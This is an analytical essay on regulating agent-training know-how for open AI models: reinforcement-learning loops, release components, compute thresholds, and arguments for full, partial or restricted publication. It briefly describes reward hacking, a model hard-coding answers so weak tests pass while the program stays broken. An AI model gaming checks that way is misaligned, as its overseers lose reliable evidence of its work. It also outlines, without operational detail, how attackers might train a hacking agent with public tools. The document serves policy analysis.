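# Governing agent-training know-how and the fine-tuning of open AI models

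## What agent-training know-how consists of and where rules can act on it

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters called weights. Developers first pretrain it on a vast body of text, which gives it a broad command of language and code. Many then train it further to work as an agent, a system that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. The method at issue is agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes this method from reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and from training aimed only at static benchmarks.

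The know-how behind such a run is everything a developer needs apart from the weights and the chips. It includes the recipe (the algorithm, settings, data mixture and order of stages), the code, the software environments in which the model practises, and the skill of people who have done it before. Developers publish much of this, often alongside weights that anyone may download. Whether anyone should restrict this sharing, and who should do it, depends on what the know-how contains and who handles it.

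### The training loop

Suppose a calendar library returns the wrong day in leap years and a user has reported the bug. A developer who wants to train a model on this bug copies the project as it stood before the fix into a container, an isolated workspace on a computer. The model gets the bug report and a command line. It searches the files, edits some of them, runs the program, may revise its edits, and submits its repair. A script then runs tests that the model has not seen. The attempt scores 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

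*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents the model as a policy π, with weights θ, that chooses actions. It represents the environment as a transition function T, which determines what happens after each action, and a reward function R. For the calendar bug, T is the container with its command line, and R is the script that runs the tests.

A single score has nothing to be compared with, so the model tries the same bug several times. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each success an "advantage" of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) calculate advantages this way in *INTELLECT-3*, for a model they released openly. The update then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable. If all eight attempts pass, or all fail, every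 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. The training method in *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore filters out such groups.

Once the weights have changed, the old attempts come from a slightly different model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers must therefore keep generating new attempts, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning they can reuse a fixed set of examples. Developers repeat the cycle, typically on many bugs at once.

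Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, ran almost exactly this loop at Salesforce. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on real bug reports from GitHub, with eight attempts per bug, each graded by a hidden test suite. Over 60 rounds of training, the success rate rose from about 0.11 to a peak near 0.6 and ended at about 0.43. The average attempt grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens as the model began to investigate for longer before editing anything. These scores are from the training tasks, so they show that the loop works but don't measure how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar projects.

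The reward can be very simple. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses +1 if all tests pass and −1 if any fails. Writing tests that only a correct solution can pass is harder. If the tests for a calendar program check only the year 2024, a model can earn the reward by hard-coding the answer for 2024 and leaving the program broken. Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed people about training environments, and they consistently stressed the need to resist this kind of gaming, known as reward hacking. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

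Some projects will not run in a container, so the developer needs a substitute for tests. For one stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a second language model to judge the repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, success rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in one set-up and from 49.8% to 50.8% in another. These gains are far smaller than Salesforce's, but the results are hard to compare because the NVIDIA model started out much stronger and its figures come from a benchmark rather than from the training tasks.

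### The parts of a release

A developer who has trained a bug-repairing agent can publish all of the work or only some of it, because its parts are fairly easy to separate.

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters that training produced | Run the model privately, copy it and train it further |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and generates text | Put the model to work, and generate attempts for new training |
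| Training framework | Software that coordinates attempts, scores and updates across many chips | Run the loop on new tasks without writing that software |
| Algorithm paper | The equations for the update and the reasons for them | Build the same update into another framework |
| Environments | The broken projects, in containers, with tools and bug reports | Let any suitable model practise, or test it |
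| Reward code | The tests and the script that turns results into a score | Score new attempts, and look for loopholes |
| Recorded attempts | Transcripts of the model at work on the bugs | Teach another model by imitation, with no reinforcement learning |
| Settings and logs | Learning rate, batch size, order of stages, curves from the run | Skip much of the trial and error, and notice when a run goes wrong |

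NVIDIA's releases show that a developer can divide the package into many parts and release them separately. *Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the training framework and the collection of environments as two separate open-source products. NVIDIA trained a later model in the family, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on 21 environments and published most of them. With *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on olympiad mathematics, it published two sets of weights under one licence and the training data, problem set and benchmark under another. It put the reinforcement learning recipe in a separate code repository.

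Luo and colleagues point out that general training frameworks supply the update but leave users to build the environment, the reward and the machinery that runs the attempts. Each attempt at the calendar bug needs its own container, because two attempts editing the same files would corrupt each other's scores, and a training run keeps hundreds of containers going at once. Updated weights also have to be sent repeatedly from the chips that compute updates to the chips that generate attempts, which *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats as a systems problem separate from the learning itself. The Salesforce framework takes over most of this work. For tools that already use a common interface, a user can define a simple new task in three fields: the tools, the instruction and the evaluator. Luo and colleagues have a product to promote, but their account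 of the gap is consistent with the effort others have put into filling it. Senghaas and colleagues, at the company Prime Intellect, hosted more than 20,000 container images with software projects already installed.

Recorded attempts deserve more attention than they usually get. Before any reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned their model on public datasets containing worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, another developer's model. A developer who withholds environments and reward code but publishes a large set of successful transcripts still gives away part of what the training achieved.

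### Open weights and open source

People often use "open weights" and "open source" interchangeably, but the difference matters for rules. A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, with or without the code and data behind them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for open-source AI. Under version 1.0, a developer must release the parameters and the complete code used to train and run the system, including the settings. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but may withhold data it cannot share. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

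European law uses "open source" more loosely. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties. To qualify, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, which rules out research-only licences. The developer must also publish the weights and information on architecture and usage. The guidelines don't require training code, so a developer could keep its whole training recipe private and still qualify, although the model would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

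Outside developers can already do much agent training on an open model when its original developer has released only the weights. Salesforce improved gpt-oss-20b at bug repair with its own framework, a published algorithm and a public collection of bugs, without OpenAI's environments or reward code.

### Counting the compute

Many legal thresholds are based on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations, used to train a model. Under the AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise.

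For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks the 6 into about 2 operations per parameter to run each token forward through the model and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

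Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models should count only active parameters, because these models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Pretraining a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, and using the total parameter count would overstate the figure almost ninefold.

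Reinforcement learning adds a cost that pretraining does not have, because the model must produce its own training material. Generating an attempt takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6, so the total is 8 × N × D. Some methods also run each attempt through a frozen reference copy of the model, to stop the weights drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2 for that and arrives at 10 × N × D. Developers throw some attempts away without learning from them, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) keeps two token counts, one for sampling and one for updates:

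C = 2 × N × D(sampled) + 6 × N × D(updated)

In the calendar bug example, with eight attempts of 33,000 tokens each and a model with 12 billion active parameters, generation takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the updates about 1.9 × 10¹⁶. Real runs use far more. Senghaas and colleagues used 256 tasks per round with 16 attempts at each. If every attempt had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, one round would have used about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 2,800 such rounds would match the compute for pretraining on a trillion tokens.

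By this arithmetic, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It usually takes a much larger share of the hardware and time, because a model writes its tokens one after another and often has to wait for a tool to respond. Senghaas and colleagues used 44 groups of eight chips to generate attempts and 16 for the updates. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that generation dominated the time and energy used in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. A regulator who counts operations and one who counts chip-hours will therefore assess the same run differently, and the difference matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training.

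The compute total can also depend on the legal definition. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model presents systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. Generated attempts clearly fit within the cumulative count, but it is debatable whether they belong in the narrower one.

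### Where rules can act

Rules can act on agent-training know-how at four points: when an author publishes it, when an upstream developer releases weights, when a modifier fine-tunes those weights, and when someone sends know-how abroad.

A university group may publish a thousand broken software projects packaged with their tests, or a company may post a training framework. These authors decide whether to publish, how much, and when, and a conference, an employer or a legislature could constrain that decision. Publication is the earliest point where rules can act, and mistakes there are the hardest to correct because nobody can recall a paper once others have copied it. The AI Act's duties for model providers mostly don't cover such authors, because they apply to those who place a model on the market, not to those who publish a paper on training models to repair bugs.

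Upstream developers decide what to release with the weights and under what licence. These developers are few and easy to identify, at least at the frontier. In the Commission's reading, a developer remains a model's provider after uploading it to a repository that someone else hosts. After someone downloads the model, however, the developer can rely only on the licence, which does little to stop a person who intends to ignore it.

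Modifiers are much harder to count. Prime Intellect is an easy one to notice. It trained INTELLECT-3 on a cluster of 512 chips over two months, starting from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. But a regulator may never notice a small team that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred bugs, and under the Commission's guidelines a modifier generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Modifiers also combine material from many places. INTELLECT-3 drew on Z.ai's weights, NVIDIA's datasets, DeepSeek's recorded reasoning and environments from a public hub, so no single upstream developer could have permitted or prevented the result.

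A person who sends know-how abroad might email reward code to a foreign colleague or spend a week teaching a foreign team how to keep a training run stable. Export law acts on the transfer itself and can cover unwritten skill, which rules at the other three points mostly do not. It can apply even inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as a "deemed export". US rules exclude technology that is already public, so what they cover depends heavily on what authors have already published.

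Defenders of openness want training methods to stay public so that outsiders can check, reproduce and improve them. Advocates of partial release would publish weights but withhold the environments, reward code and data that make further agent training easier. Frontier laboratories that keep their methods secret publish neither the weights nor these materials. Supporters of modifier duties would place legal responsibility on whoever changes a model substantially, since the original developer cannot foresee every change. Supporters of export control would require a license to transfer advanced training know-how to foreign rivals, as states already do for other sensitive technologies. Those who distrust compute thresholds would have duties begin when a model shows a specified ability, however little compute was used to train it.

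## The case for keeping training methods public

Most people who want training methods to stay public defend open models in general. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is more specific. In a 2026 Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, he reserved the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Ai2 releases both. According to *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the institute also publishes training recipes and intermediate checkpoints, and offers its Tülu models as a guide to training after pretraining. The Open Source Initiative stated its own preference in the title of a September 2026 statement, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*.

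The broadest support for this view is in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft posted on 24 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Prime Intellect, the model library Hugging Face and Lambert's publication Interconnects AI. Ai2 is not on the list. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing a training recipe. Meta, for example, signed the letter, and in August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, without sharing everything that went into it, according to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. The letter touches on methods in two places. Its signatories ask government to invest in shared training assets such as datasets and tools, and they ask policymakers not to treat ordinary distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, as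 misappropriation.

The US government has taken a similar position. In a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "leading open models founded on American values". FedScoop reported that the plan treats these models as geostrategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and academic research. A year later, supporters were less confident of the government's backing. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interpreted the July letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights.

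### Outside scrutiny

The letter's signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) borrows the open-source software saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The saying fits training code and reward scripts better than it fits weights, because programmers can read code line by line but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

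In the case of the calendar program whose tests check only the year 2024, an outsider who has just the weights may notice that the trained model tends to hard-code its answers, but will have to guess why. Someone who also has the reward code can see which tests are missing, add them, retrain the model and find out whether the habit goes away. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that weights are enough for several kinds of safety research, but that researchers need the training data to trace a model's biases to their source or to find out whether a benchmark score is inflated because the model saw the questions in training.

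This is the best argument for publishing methods as well as weights, though it has two weaknesses. First, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, access makes scrutiny possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Second, finding a fault doesn't ensure that every copy of a model gets corrected. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the company hosting a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, whereas a correction to an open model reaches only those who adopt it. Similarly, an author can fix faulty reward code quickly, but every model already trained with it keeps the behavior it learned.

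A laboratory could show its reward code to a few auditors in confidence. Defenders of openness reply that the laboratory or the state would then choose the auditors, and that the people who spot a fault are often people nobody would have chosen.

### Defenders and small laboratories

A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do may not want to send the code to an outside company. It can instead run an open model on its own machines and, if training methods are public, train the model on its own past bugs, much as Salesforce trained gpt-oss-20b. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) calls wide access the best way to let defenders secure their own sites.

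A model trained to find bugs for repair also learns much of what an attacker needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, treats the balance between attack and defence as unsettled and warns that defensive tools can also help attackers. The case for keeping training methods public therefore depends on defenders making better use of them than attackers, which can't be assumed in organisations that are slow to install updates.

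Small laboratories have a different reason to want the methods. If they know how to train agents, they can keep improving the weights they already have instead of waiting for the next release. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) surveys about 1,500 mainline open models and describes them as crucial to researchers and entrepreneurs. Many of the most popular come from China. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, describes anxiety among the start-ups and research institutions that depend on them, now that Beijing has proposed export controls.

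Training a model with published methods still requires chips, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the hardware market. Published methods are therefore more useful to a funded start-up or a university with a computing cluster than to most of the people advocates say they help.

### Concentration of power

Lambert and Xu call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. They also object that Anthropic reduced the capability of its most advanced model when people used it to improve someone else's model. If they are right, researchers who rely on a closed model for their own AI work need a competitor's permission, and public methods give them an alternative. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a related political argument in an August 2026 essay, calling an "extreme concentration of power" a problematic route to safety. Kapoor and colleagues argue more narrowly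 that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while users of an open model can change this.

Many who make this argument would profit if it succeeded. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observed that Nvidia needs many small builders buying chips, and that Meta's open models undercut closed rivals at no cost to its advertising business. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do make a long list of signatories weak evidence for it.

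Naam considers concentration the greatest risk, but he thinks competition between several closed laboratories already removes much of the danger of a monopoly, and that open weights reduce it further. The case for openness on these grounds is therefore weaker in a market with four or five strong closed developers than in a market with one. He says his preference would change if there were a convincing reason to think that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

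### What nobody can recall, and where else rules could act

Mozilla signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), questions what the power to revoke access achieves. A laboratory can cut off its own customers, but not the people it fears most, who were never customers. The developers of leading open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are mostly outside Washington's reach.

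Krikorian's point about weights is stronger for methods, because a weight file is large and a training recipe may fill only a few pages. The advantage calculation for the calendar bug is a single subtraction that engineers in any country can program from memory. An American rule against publishing it now would restrain only Americans.

This argument covers only methods already known abroad. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight release as having "no undo button". The same irreversibility makes it pointless to suppress an old method, but it is also a reason to hesitate before publishing a new one. Defenders of openness sometimes extend the argument from old methods to new ones without noticing this difference.

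If rules can't usefully restrict publication, they have to target something else. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Kapoor and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without consent. They think it is too late to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but feasible to crack down on models tailored to making such images and on the platforms that carry them. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, regardless of which model the customer used or how it was trained.

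Chip controls would fit the same logic, since officials can count chips but not copies of an idea. The signatories instead ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours chip controls, according to the Hindustan Times editorial.

Rules on deployment work reasonably well for companies that sell access to a model, but badly for people who run one privately, because, as Tse and colleagues note, the original developer can no longer see what happens to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that no law can both let anyone post any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. A state can accept punishing fraud or harassment after the fact, but punishment comes too late for an attack that kills many people. For such attacks, advocates of openness have to rely on the claim that a given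 release adds little to what attackers can already do.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues devised a test of marginal risk that can be used to examine that claim. Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release creates compared with a baseline, such as existing technology or a closed model. The test has six steps: name the threat, establish the risk that exists without the release, list existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state the assumptions. They designed it for open models, but one could also apply it to a training framework.

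If a company publishes a framework like the one Luo and colleagues built at Salesforce, a criminal group with a few good programmers could misuse it. The group could download an open-weight model, replace the bug reports with a collection of vulnerable programs, and reward the model whenever it breaks into one.

Some of this risk exists already. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until something fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. The group can also download open models and other public frameworks, including NVIDIA's. The group still faces the usual defences. Security teams look for flaws and patch them, companies pay outsiders to report bugs, and well-run networks have several layers of protection, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything.

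The fourth step is to estimate what the new framework adds, which is mostly a saving in engineering time. The group still needs chips, vulnerable programs and a score that the model can't cheat. The framework might save a few weeks if NVIDIA's framework is already available, or many months if there is no public framework. These are guesses, and testing them would require timing similar teams on the same task with and without the framework.

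The framework does fairly well on the fifth step because a software company can use it to train a model that repairs bugs. Kapoor and colleagues argue that defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The last step shows how much this defensive advantage depends on their assumptions that defenders would invest in such tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

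On those assumptions, they judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk through automated vulnerability detection, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it. But *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes AI systems as very good and perhaps superhuman at hacking. Someone who repeated the test today could follow the same six steps and reach a different answer. Releases can also fail the test. Even in 2024, the same researchers found considerable added risk in sexual images made without consent.

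The test still favours publishing a general framework that has several public equivalents. The case for publishing a large collection of break-in tasks with reliable scoring is less clear, so some open developers would withhold that collection and release the rest.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that this didn't show the studies to be wrong. Much of the dispute is about who must supply the missing analysis. Advocates of openness tend to hold that whoever wants a restriction must demonstrate the added risk. *Beyond the Binary* takes the other side and warns against reading the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. The test can't settle this, and its designers list other omissions, including the benefits of a release, the downsides of not releasing, and unforeseen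 dangers.

### When small additions accumulate

The most serious objection to the test is that each release can pass it while the total risk becomes intolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Suppose a team needs twelve months to build everything required to train a hacking agent, and each of ten published tools cuts the remaining time by a fifth. Each author can truthfully report a modest time saving over what was already public. With all ten tools, the team needs about 1.3 months (12 × 0.8¹⁰).

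The parts of training know-how depend on one another, which complicates judging what each publication adds, because the answer can depend on the order in which they appear. Training an agent requires both a framework and environments to run in it. If both are scarce, whoever publishes first seems to add almost nothing and whoever publishes second seems to add everything, although the two contributed equally.

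One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases only against earlier open releases a "slippery slope". Under a fixed baseline, the tenth author in the example would have to report the full saving of 10.7 months.

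But the same arithmetic gives defenders of openness a good reply. If any one of the ten authors had kept quiet while the other nine published, the team would have lost only about ten days. Restraint by one author, or one country, achieves very little unless the others join in. The weakness of this reply is that everyone can use it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that companies might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' safety policies already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. The ten-day figure also doesn't establish whether 1.3 months is safe.

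Defenders of keeping training methods public can also argue that society adapts. A given tool does less damage if hospitals patch their systems faster and DNA companies screen their orders. The 2025 safety report accepts that such measures could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. The 2026 report found little concrete evidence on how well they work against AI-related harms, and described the known investment in them as small compared with spending on AI itself.

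Some open developers have accepted the objection in part. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, acknowledge that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, set stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and suspend a release that crosses a red line. Z.ai staged the release of its own GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Both the recommendations and the staged release are much more cautious than the July letter, whose signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights but propose no point at which a developer should withhold them.

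## The case for releasing weights while withholding environments, reward code and data

Advocates of partial release think open developers should publish a model's weights, and usually a paper on the method, but withhold the materials that make it easy to train the model further for dangerous work, such as a large collection of hacking tasks with reliable scoring.

A criminal group that wants to train a hacking agent needs hundreds of vulnerable programs packaged with a script that scores each break-in. If developers withhold this collection, the group would have to build and test its own, which might take months. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on its own past bugs doesn't need the collection, so withholding it might barely affect the bank. The argument fails if attackers can easily find or build a substitute, or if they can already do most of what they want with the weights alone.

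### Which parts carry the hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others come from a general idea. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and even a demonstration that something is possible can prompt others to try. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which pointing out a potent way of doing harm adds to the risk, even if it was already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to find it among countless others.

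In these terms, the vulnerable programs, the scoring script and the recorded attempts are data. Anyone who has read about agent training already knows the idea, which is that a model can learn to break into software if a program rewards it for doing so. A developer who withholds this data therefore limits only the data hazard. Publishing a paper on how well the data worked spreads the idea and draws attention to it, and a public warning that the data is too dangerous to release could do the same. Bostrom observed that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that hidden information is valuable.

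Bostrom catalogued the hazards of information but did not weigh them against its benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) partly did so in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which asks when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. Defenders' gains depend on the same factors, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and what it costs to put in place everywhere.

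Publication therefore helps some people much more than others. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new scientific insight helps very capable groups that had almost reached it. Code helps groups that are less capable, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

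Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning also applies to environments for training agents, which they didn't discuss. Ready-made break-in tasks would be most useful to a group that has chips and good programmers but lacks the time or security expertise to assemble hundreds of tasks and check the scoring. A national intelligence service could probably build its own, and a lone amateur who can't keep a training run going would get little from them.

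The argument for withholding also depends on how easily defenders can respond. Shevlane and Dafoe consider ordinary software flaws a good case for disclosure, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. They contrast this with a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. That attack exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no update can remove. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

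Break-in tasks differ from the software flaws because a model trained on the tasks may be able to attack programs outside the collection, even after vendors patch every program in it. Defenders would benefit mainly by training their own models on the tasks, and it is hard to predict how many would do so.

Researchers often defend a risky publication by pointing out that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what decision they want the whole field to adopt. The rule addresses the example of the ten published tools, where any one author's decision not to publish would have delayed the attackers by only about ten days. An author who accepts the rule knows which norm to support but can't make the other nine follow it. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress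 and economic growth, so a publication could fail their test and still be worthwhile.

### GPT-2 and the H5N1 papers

OpenAI tried partial release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and held back the larger ones and the training data. It released the other versions in May, August and November, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters.

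*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in those nine months OpenAI arranged for four academic partners to study misuse, bias and the detection of generated text, and watched online forums for signs of abuse. Its staff found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and no significant move to act on it. They acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe.

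Before the nine months were over, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. A student in Munich also replicated the model but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI had accepted that obscurity was no longer workable, because it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

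The episode is good evidence that a developer can stage a release and use the time for research, but weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because OpenAI saw little attempted misuse at any stage. Solaiman and colleagues expected staging to affect mainly actors of low and moderate skill, who are also the most likely to benefit from ready-made training materials.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research concerned a method, so it is a closer parallel to withholding reward code. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to model transmission among humans. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that all 23 members of a US biosecurity advisory board voted to recommend that the journals *Science* and *Nature* remove key details, which would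 go only to researchers who needed to know them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal authority over publication. The journals and the scientists agreed anyway, although *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the details to researchers who asked.

People on both sides of the dispute wanted some scientists to have the details. The board's chair said the board did not want to withhold them from people with a legitimate need, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that Fouchier wanted full publication mainly so that scientists monitoring the virus in affected countries could respond if they found the same mutations in the field.

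In March 2012 the board reversed itself and recommended full publication of revised versions of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. By then its members thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. One of them, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that they also "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argue that the board had exaggerated what an attacker could do with written methods alone, because so much laboratory skill never gets written down.

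An open developer who promises to share withheld environments with legitimate researchers could run into the same difficulty. Someone would have to decide who qualifies and check their identities, for years and in many countries. But delivery would be easier than it was for the flu papers, because an environment is software that its owner can let approved researchers use on a server without giving them a copy.

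### What recent releases contain

Open developers already differ widely in how much agent-training material they publish. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes its methods in detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the full training objective and several techniques for keeping a run stable, and describes generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agent training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate them. The abstract of that report lists only the model checkpoints as available for download.

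Teams that train research agents, which search for information and write sourced reports, have gone further. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) announces the release of the model, the framework and "complete solutions". *QUEST* (2026), from a group at Ohio State University, presents its recipe as a more important contribution than the models.

| Release | What the developer publishes | Agent-training material left out, or with no download announced |
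|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Weights, inference code, a detailed account of the algorithm | The generated environments and prompts, the reward models |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Checkpoints of two models, an account of the training stages | Data for training the specialists, the reward models |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Weights | Environments, reward code |
| *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* | Model, framework, "complete solutions" | Unclear, because the abstract doesn't define "complete solutions" |
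| *QUEST* | Models, with a recipe for generating tasks and training on them | No stated omission |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | Weights, training framework, most of its 21 environments | The remaining environments |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | Weights, training framework, recipe, environments | No stated omission |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Weights, training data, code, recipe, intermediate checkpoints | No stated omission |

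To use Bostrom's distinction, DeepSeek shares the ideas in its reports but keeps most of the data. A capable team that reads the reports learns that generated environments work, roughly how many DeepSeek used, and which scoring methods suited which tasks, but it would still have to write the programs.

These omissions don't correspond to how dangerous the material is. DeepSeek's unpublished material covers ordinary work such as mathematics, coding and search, and Ai2, NVIDIA and Prime Intellect publish material on the same subjects. If DeepSeek were withholding its collection to prevent misuse, it would probably publish the harmless parts.

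### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

Bostrom's typology distinguishes an "enemy hazard", in which information strengthens someone who may attack, from an "intellectual property hazard", in which it strengthens a business rival. A company that keeps its environments private avoids both hazards, so outsiders can't tell from that decision alone which one motivated it.

DeepSeek has an obvious commercial reason to keep its generated environments from competitors. The introduction to its V3.2 report lists three weaknesses that hold open models back, including too little investment in training after pretraining and poor generalisation by agents. It presents the environments as a remedy for poor generalisation. The introductions to the V3.2 and V4 reports treat environments and rewards as engineering and don't mention misuse.

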